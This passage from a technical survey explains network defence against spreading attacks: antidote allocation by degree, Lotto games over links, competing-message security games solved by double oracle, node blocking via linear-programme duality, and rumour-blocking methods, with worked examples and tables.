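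The degree rule uses more antidote than this star needs. The same reasoning shows that if the outer nodes keep a cure rate of 1, the centre needs only a little over 2,500 units instead of 10,000. Expanders, which are networks without bottlenecks, leave less room for improvement. Borgs and colleagues showed that when a fixed share of an expander's nodes start out infected, any successful allocation needs an amount of antidote comparable to the sum of the degrees.

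### Following the infection instead

Curing nodes according to their number of infected neighbours resembles contact tracing. Chung and colleagues note that simulations and mathematical analysis have both found contact tracing ineffective in some cases, especially on large networks with hubs and short distances between nodes. The appeal of curing nodes this way is that it seems to use less antidote, because it sends antidote only where there is an outbreak.

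In the star with 10,000 outer nodes, suppose each node has a basic cure rate of 1, plus 1 for each infected neighbour. When many outer nodes are infected, the centre recovers quickly, but they also reinfect it quickly. With β = 0.5, the centre is infected about a third of the time whether 500 or 5,000 outer nodes are infected, which is enough to keep about one outer node in nine infected. Under the degree rule, the centre's cure rate is 10,000 even when the outbreak is small, so the outbreak can't sustain itself.

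Responding to an outbreak can still work if the defender plans the response better. Drakopoulos, Ozdaglar and Tsitsiklis (2014), in *An efficient curing policy for epidemics on graphs*, developed a policy that moves curing resources as the infection changes. The policy quickly contains the infection on networks of bounded degree if the budget is large enough.

Chung and colleagues apply the degree rule only within a cluster around the first infected nodes, giving each node there an amount of antidote equal to its degree. This works if few links leave the cluster and the first infections are well inside it. With one initial infection and β = 0.5, their theorem guarantees at least an 80% chance that the infection dies out quickly if at most one in 40 of the cluster's link ends leads outside. A community whose degrees add up to 400 could have up to ten links to the rest of the network. A small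 community needs no more antidote when it belongs to a network of millions, because the amount depends on the cluster.

A defender who immunises hubs instead of curing them faster may have to immunise many of them. *Targeted Immunisation Thresholds for the Contact Process on Power-Law Trees* (Fernley and Jacob, 2023) studies trees with very unequal degrees, where an epidemic can persist at any infection rate, however low. Immunising a small share of nodes at random does not change this. Immunising every node above a certain degree helps only if the cut-off is low enough. If it is too high, the epidemic is about as likely to survive as before, because the remaining hubs are still large enough to sustain it.

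Well-connected nodes can spread a defense as well as an attack. *A Stochastic Model of Active Cyber Defense Dynamics* (Xu, Lu and Li, 2013) models a defender whose "good worms" spread from secure computers and clean up compromised ones. Starting with the best-connected computers helps the defender a lot on power-law networks but little on random graphs, where computers have more similar numbers of connections.

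No attacker directs the infection in Borgs and colleagues' model. Their guarantee covers every set of initial infections, so an attacker who chose only the starting nodes could not defeat the degree rule. But the proof assumes that each link transmits at a fixed rate, which an attacker able to concentrate its effort on a few links could exceed. The model also allows captured nodes to recover, whereas in the security diffusion game capture is permanent and protection can only delay it.

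### Fighting over links

*The Defense of Networked Targets in General Lotto games* (Aghajan, Paarporn and Marden, 2023) tests protection proportional to degree against an attacker who can strike any node. Both players divide resources among the nodes, and whoever sends more to a node wins it. They compete for links, and the defender keeps a link only by winning the nodes at both ends. The attack doesn't spread between nodes, but a defender who loses a hub loses all of its links.

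If the defender has X units and the network has m links, the degree rule gives a node with d links dX/(2m) units. The attacker therefore needs X/(2m) units per link to win any single node, whether or not it is a hub. It needs more units per link only if it wins two neighbouring nodes, because the link between them then counts twice.

On a star, ring or line of 100 nodes, the attacker can break every link with half the defender's resources. It can take only the outer nodes of the star, or every second node of the ring or line, and so avoid spending resources on both ends of the same link. In a complete network every pair of nodes is linked, so each additional node the attacker wins has some links that are already broken.

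The table shows the share of links that survive the best attack on 100 nodes. The final column is the share the defender can guarantee on average, on any network, by randomising.

| Attacker's resources | Star, ring or line | Complete network | Guarantee with randomising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the defender's | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

Aghajan and colleagues' simulations produced the same order. Measured against the randomised guarantee, the degree rule did worst on stars, rings and lines, better on random graphs as the number of links rose, and best on the complete network.

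On most networks, finding the best attack is NP-hard, so the simulations used a greedy one. At each step, the attacker finds the node whose capture would break the most remaining links per unit of resources, and takes it if it has enough resources left. At the end, it compares the result with taking only the highest-degree node, and uses the better attack.

The greedy attack always breaks at least 1 − 1/√e (about 39%) of the number of links the best attack would break. So if it breaks 30% of the links, the best attack might break as many as 76%. The simulated results are therefore an upper limit on how well the degree rule protects against the best attack. A slower method would raise the guarantee to about 63%.

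The degree rule is not always the best fixed allocation either. On a star, it puts half the defender's resources on the centre. When the attacker has a quarter of the defender's resources, just over a quarter would be enough to keep the attacker from winning the centre. If the defender puts only that much there and divides the rest equally among the outer nodes, about two thirds of the links survive instead of half.

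Randomising helps much more. When the defender has at least twice the attacker's resources, it draws a total at random between 0 and 2X and divides it among the nodes in proportion to degree. Aghajan and colleagues proved that this strategy is optimal on every bipartite network, meaning one whose nodes form two groups with links only between the groups. These networks include all trees, such as stars and lines, and rings with an even number of nodes. The defender's expected share of links is then 1 − Y/X on every bipartite network, whatever its shape.

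Part of this advantage comes from an unusual rule in General Lotto games that lets a player sometimes exceed its budget if it stays within it on average. The guarantee would not apply to a security team with a fixed number of staff, because the team could not double its effort on a random day.

### Why the hub matters

In network design, a hub matters when the attacker has to pass through it. A node's degree is only a rough guide to this, because an attacker can go around the hub of a wheel but has to pass through the middle node of a line to reach the other end.

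The same is true when the hub's only role is to hold the network together. Dziubiński and colleagues describe how to defend an existing network when its value depends on connection and attacks are expensive. The defender should first find the sets of nodes whose removal would split the network and be worth the cost to the attacker. It should then protect the fewest nodes needed to block every such set that is worth defending against. On a star of four nodes with f(x) = x², removing the centre reduces the value from 16 to 3, while removing an outer node reduces it only to 9.

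An infected hub can infect all its neighbours at once, so the danger it poses as a source of infection is directly proportional to its degree. In the security diffusion game, where the attacker captures one node at a time, a hub's degree matters more in a long attack. This is consistent with the High Degree rule's success on large preferential-attachment networks.

In the Lotto game, a hub's degree is also exactly what the defender loses when the hub falls. Protecting nodes in proportion to their degree therefore gives the attacker the same gain per unit of effort from any single node, but the attacker can still find a good combination, such as every second node of a ring. An attacker in the diffusion game can also still surround a hub first. Nobody plans the route of an infection, which is one reason the degree rule has a much stronger guarantee against epidemics.

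## Blocking a spread with a rival message or a few immune nodes

In the security diffusion game, the defender can divide protection as finely as it likes. But many defenders have only a few teams or vaccines and must choose a handful of nodes. They can make these nodes immune, or use them to start a rival message that wins people over before the attacker does.

Suppose ten nodes form a ring, contagion is certain, and the defender knows where the attack will start. Making one neighbour of the starting node immune saves only that neighbour, because the attack goes round the other way. A rival message started there instead saves five nodes, because it also spreads round the ring. If the defender can also use the starting node's other neighbour, a second immune node saves eight more nodes, while a second rival message saves four more.

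In this setting, adding starting nodes for a rival message has diminishing returns, whereas immune nodes protect far more of the network together than separately. This makes a rival message easier to plan, since a defender can choose good starting nodes one at a time.

### Two competing messages

*Security Games for Controlling Contagion* (Tsai, Nguyen and Tambe, 2012) studies a contest in which both sides spread a message. Its example is counterinsurgency, where a government and an insurgent group compete for the support of local leaders, who influence each other. *Game-Theoretic Target Selection in Contagion-Based Domains* (Tsai, Nguyen and colleagues, 2014) gives a fuller account.

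Each side secretly chooses a fixed number of starting nodes. Each newly won node then has one chance to win over each undecided neighbour, with a probability that depends on the link. If both sides choose the same starting node, or both messages reach a node at the same moment, a coin toss decides who gets it. Once won, a node never changes sides. The game is zero-sum, and the attacker's score is the number of nodes it wins.

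In this example, three nodes, A, B and C, are in a row, each side has one starting node, and the contagion probability is 0.3. The table shows the average number of nodes the attacker wins.

| Attacker starts at | Defender at A | Defender at B | Defender at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.695 | 1 | 1.255 |
| B | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| C | 1.255 | 1 | 0.695 |

Without a defender, the attacker would start at B and win 1.6 nodes. If the defender always starts at B, the attacker does better by starting at an end, where it wins exactly one node. But if the attacker always starts at A, the defender should start there too. Neither side can settle on one node, so both have to randomise with a mixed strategy, which assigns probabilities to several choices. In counterinsurgency, randomising also makes it harder for insurgents to ambush the visiting teams.

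### The double oracle method

A computer can solve a small game like this directly from its table, but the table grows very quickly. If each side picks three starting nodes from a network of 12, each has 220 choices, and the table has 48,400 pairs. Tsai and colleagues estimated the score of each pair from 20,000 simulated spreads, so the full table takes nearly a billion simulations. If each side picks 50 starting nodes from a network of 1,000, each has nearly 10⁸⁵ choices.

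The double oracle method avoids building the full table:

1. Give each side one or a few choices, and solve the small game that results.
2. Find each side's best reply to the other's mixed strategy, searching all the choices in the full game.
3. Add these replies to the small game and solve it again.
4. Stop when neither side has a reply that improves its score.

The next table applies the method to the three-node row, starting with only B for each side.

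| Round | Attacker's choices | Defender's choices | Attacker's average score | New best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | 0.80 | Attacker adds A |
| 2 | A, B | B | 1.00 | Defender adds A |
| 3 | A, B | A, B | 0.92 | Attacker adds C |
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B | 1.00 | Defender adds C |
| 5 | A, B, C | A, B, C | 0.99 | None |

In round 3, for example, the attacker chooses randomly between A and B, while the defender starts at A a quarter of the time and at B otherwise. The attacker could then win 1.06 nodes by starting at C, so C is added to its choices.

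In the final solution, the defender starts at B 62% of the time and at each end 19% of the time. The attacker starts at each end 48% of the time and at B only 5%. It mostly avoids B, the best-connected node, because the defender is usually there. Randomising barely helps the defender in such a small network, since it would lose only 0.01 more nodes by always starting at B.

The solution is an equilibrium of the full game because the last search covered every choice and found no improvement. The method saved no work on this row, which needed all three nodes, but on larger networks most choices never enter the small game.

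### Why the best replies are approximate

The double oracle method still has to find best replies, but finding the best set of starting nodes is NP-hard. Even calculating the exact average score for one pair of choices is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an NP-complete problem. Simulation can estimate the average score to any desired accuracy, but it is slow.

For the first difficulty, Tsai and colleagues use a greedy method that adds one starting node at a time, always the one that helps most. Because of diminishing returns, it achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible improvement. If the defender's replies are greedy and the attacker's are exact, the final defence has a similar guarantee. When the best defence would keep 80 nodes out of the attacker's hands, this one keeps at least 51. (The printed theorem uses negative payoffs, which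 would make the approximate defence better than the best one. The proof works if the defender's payoff is the number of nodes the attacker fails to win.)

The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker's replies are also approximate, because the method may stop when its search has missed a better attack. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) accepts the same limitation in a different game, where an approximate search for replies leads to an approximate equilibrium. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026) describes another option for large games, an extension that trains the replies by reinforcement learning.

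Tsai and colleagues also tried two faster ways to find replies:

- **LSMI** (Local Shortest-paths for Multiple Influencers) keeps the greedy method but replaces the simulations with a rough calculation. It considers only the shortest likely path from each starting node, and ignores paths with a probability below 0.001. At a contagion probability of 0.3, this rules out anything more than five steps away.
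- **PageRank** scores each node by its connections, giving more credit for links to high-scoring nodes. The attacker takes the nodes with the highest scores and ignores the defender. The defender takes the highest-scoring neighbours of the attacker's starting nodes.

The table shows roughly how large a scale-free network each combination could handle in 20 minutes. Solving the full table directly worked only for networks of up to 11 or 12 nodes.

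| Defender's replies | Attacker's replies | Nodes | Starting nodes for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Exact | 15 | 3 |
| Greedy | Exact | 20 | 3 |
| Greedy | Greedy | 100 | 3 |
| LSMI | LSMI | 450 | 20 |
| LSMI | PageRank | 700 | 20 |
| PageRank | PageRank | over 1,000 | 20 |

A battalion in Afghanistan had 5 to 30 teams for a network of 300 to 500 leaders. Only the faster methods could handle a problem that large, and they have no guarantee.

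### Leadership networks and scale-free networks

The first test used a leadership network based on real data from one Afghan district. It has 73 nodes, with a central cluster of district leaders and seven village areas. A few leaders in each village have links outside it. All the methods that finished in time protected this network about equally well.

The methods reached this result in different ways. PageRank defenders mostly chose two well-connected district leaders and an ordinary member of the largest village, all next to likely starting points for the attacker. LSMI defenders chose the likely starting points themselves, where winning the coin toss would eliminate the attack.

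Larger synthetic networks consisted of several copies of a 70-node district linked through their leaders, and each side had three starting nodes per district. On these networks, LSMI defenders did only very slightly better than PageRank defenders.

The gap was much wider on scale-free networks, where defences based on PageRank did noticeably worse, both on networks of 20 to 100 nodes and on networks of 80 to 260 nodes with ten starting nodes for each side. According to its abstract, the 2012 paper found the same contrast on a real social network. PageRank still helped, though. In tests on 80, 160 and 240 nodes, every combination of the two fast methods reduced the attacker's winnings by at least 30%.

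If the contagion probability is 0.3 and the attacker starts at one node of a ten-node clique, it wins 9.1 nodes on average without a defender. A rival message starting at a neighbouring node cuts this to 4.8, and one starting at the attacker's own node cuts it to 4.5. The rival message's starting point hardly matters here because every node in a clique is adjacent to all the others.

Suppose the attacker starts at the centre of a ten-node star, where it would win 3.7 nodes without a defender. A rival message at an outer node leaves the attacker with 3.4, because that node links only to the centre and the rival can't protect any others. A rival message at the centre leaves the attacker with 1.85. Scale-free networks contain many hubs whose neighbours have few other links, so a defender limited to those neighbours often has no good choice.

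The attacker's method mattered less, probably because the attacker has few good starting points on these networks. Using LSMI for the defender's replies and PageRank for the attacker's was faster than using LSMI for both, and the resulting defence did nearly as well. As the networks grew, both sides settled on a smaller set of choices.

Tsai and colleagues could not calculate exact attacks on larger networks, so they scored every defence there against a greedy attack. They call this score "more conservative", but it is only a lower bound on the damage an optimal attack could do. They argue that a real attacker is unlikely to do better because the problem is hard, but worst-case hardness offers no more protection here than it does against steered attacks.

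### Blocking nodes before the attack

*Blocking Adversarial Influence in Social Networks*, by Jia and colleagues, presents the node-blocking game mentioned earlier. The defender chooses which nodes to block without randomising, and the attacker responds by choosing the starting nodes, or seeds, from which the attack spreads by chance.

Choosing which nodes to block is hard even when the attacker does not respond. *Influence Minimization via Blocking Strategies* (2023) proves that the problem is NP-hard when the attack's starting points are known.

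Jia and colleagues simplify the attack to make the problem manageable. A seed dominates itself and its neighbours, and an attack's score is the number of nodes its seeds together dominate. This is the same as assuming that contagion is certain but stops after one step.

The simplification does not account for the fact that an immune node can cut a network in two. Suppose seven nodes stand in a row, the attacker seeds one of them, and contagion always spreads to neighboring nodes unless they are blocked, with no limit on distance. The attacker can infect at most three nodes if the middle node is blocked, but six if an end node is blocked. The domination score is three in both cases, because a seed in a row dominates at most itself and its two neighbors.

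Even after this change, the defender has to minimise a number that the attacker is trying to maximise. Jia and colleagues turn this into a single minimisation in two steps:

1. **Relaxation.** They let the attacker use fractions of a seed, such as half a seed on each of two nodes. This gives the attacker more options, so its best score can only go up. The result is an upper limit on what whole seeds can achieve.
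2. **Duality.** The relaxed attack is a linear programme, and every linear programme that maximises something has a partner, or dual, that minimises something and has the same best value. For example, if no remaining node has more than seven neighbours, five seeds can dominate at most 5 × 8 = 40 nodes. The dual looks for the lowest limit that arguments of this kind can establish.

The defender can then choose the blocked nodes and search for the lowest limit at the same time, since both are minimisations. This gives a defence and an upper limit on the domination score of any attack against it.

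The ceiling is very close to the true value in practice. In an email network of 1,005 people, 20 whole seeds could dominate 782 nodes, and the ceiling from the relaxation was 784. This was the largest relative gap in 12 tests on two real networks. On random networks of 15 to 65 nodes, the method's defences were close to the optimal ones found by constraint generation and took much less time to compute.

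### How much the degree rule gives up

The combined programme is still too slow for large networks. Jia and colleagues therefore rank the nodes by degree and let the defender choose which to block only from those near the top. Allowing more candidates gives a better defence but makes the search slower.

They tested this pruning on the 1,858-node friendship network of the website Hamsterster. The defender blocked 400 nodes and the attacker had 30 seeds. The last two columns show how many nodes are lost to an attack that maximises domination and to a greedy attack that spreads with probability 0.4 per link.

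| Length of the list | Running time in seconds | Loss by domination | Loss to the spreading attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 7.4 | 210 | 189 |
| 500 | 12.8 | 194 | 154 |
| 550 | 17.4 | 175 | 147 |
| 600 | 131 | 164 | 138 |
| 639 | 589 | 155 | 133 |

The first row is the same as blocking the 400 best-connected nodes, because the defender has to use the whole list. In the last row, the defender can choose better nodes, and losses are 26% lower than in the first row for the domination attack and 29% lower for the spreading attack, even though the choice is still limited to the top third of the network by degree. A longer list might reduce losses further, but the solver could no longer finish in a reasonable time.

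The degree rule probably performs worse because it does not account for the neighbours that hubs often share. Blocking one hub does little if the attacker can reach the same neighbours through another.

The defence was designed to reduce the domination score, so its improvement against the spreading attack is good evidence that the score is a useful approximation. But this test may have favoured the score. With 400 hubs gone, the spreading attack reached fewer nodes than lie within one step of a domination attack's seeds, so long chains of infection probably mattered little. The approximation could do much worse on networks where an attack can travel far through a few bridges.

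On generated networks of 64 nodes with five seeds, Jia and colleagues compared their method with a wider range of rules, including blocking by degree, betweenness and PageRank. Their method did best overall, but the centrality rules came close on preferential-attachment networks. They suggest this is because these networks have a few obvious hubs, which simple rules can identify. On larger real networks, they compared the pruned method only with the degree rule, and the pruned method generally did better.

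Exact solutions may be possible for larger problems than constraint generation can handle. *A branch-and-cut algorithm for submodular interdiction games* (2021) tests a related game in which the defender removes some of the attacker's options and the attacker uses the rest to cover as much as possible. Its specialised method solved 104 of 108 cases exactly and came within 3% of the optimum on the other four. A general-purpose solver still had an optimality gap of at least 54% after an hour.

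### Keeping some protection in reserve

A defender who can react quickly may not want to choose every immune node in advance. *Multilevel Approaches for the Critical Node Problem* adds a third stage, in which the defender protects more nodes after seeing where the attack started. In the version that *An Expansion-Based Approach for Quantified Integer Programming* (2025) uses to test a solver, the infection then spreads to every node it can reach without passing through a vaccinated or protected one.

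Suppose 15 nodes stand in a row, the attacker infects one, and the defender can make two nodes immune. If the defender immunizes both before the attack, the best it can do is split the row into pieces of five, four and four, and it loses five nodes. If it immunizes the middle node before the attack and waits until after the infection to choose the other, it loses four. If it waits to choose both, it can block the infected node on both sides and lose only one.

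Holding immune nodes in reserve helps only if the defender reacts before the infection spreads, and it helps less when the attacker's starting node has many neighbours. If the attack starts at the centre of a star, two immune nodes in reserve would save only two outer nodes, while using one in advance to protect the centre would limit the loss to one node.

### When the attacker does not respond

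Recent work on rival messages often assumes that the attacker's starting nodes are fixed and known. *Time-Critical Adversarial Influence Blocking Maximization* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2025) adds a deadline, which is useful when a rumour matters only until election day.

The method first simulates the attack many times to estimate how likely each node is to be infected. It then works backwards from individual nodes to find where a rival message could start and still arrive before the attacker's. Finally, it picks the starting nodes one at a time, counting for each only the nodes that earlier choices would not already have saved.

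Shi and colleagues tested the new method on four real networks of between 1,461 and 400,727 nodes. In the main comparison, the attacker had the 100 best-connected nodes and the spread lasted three steps. The method did almost as well as a greedy method based on simulation and was at least 1,000 times faster. Starting rival messages at the best-connected remaining nodes gave the worst results of all the methods. A well-connected node is little help if the attacker's message would not have reached its neighbours by the deadline, or if it reaches them before the rival message does.

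Giving credit only for additional people also helps rules based on other measures of importance. *Locating Debunkers for Rumor Mitigation in Directed Networks* (2026) adjusts centrality rules in this way to choose people to correct a rumour. The adjusted rules did better than the originals in 192 of 200 comparisons.

These results are strong evidence against ranking nodes separately, but weaker evidence about how to defend against an attacker who can respond. *Scalable Fair Influence Blocking Maximization via Approximately Monotonic Submodular Optimization* (2026) gives the attacker the 50 best-connected nodes and calls this the "standard adversarial assumption". In the three-node row, an attacker who followed that assumption would always start at B. The defender would start there too and expect to lose 0.8 nodes, but an attacker who anticipated this would start at an end instead and win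 one node.
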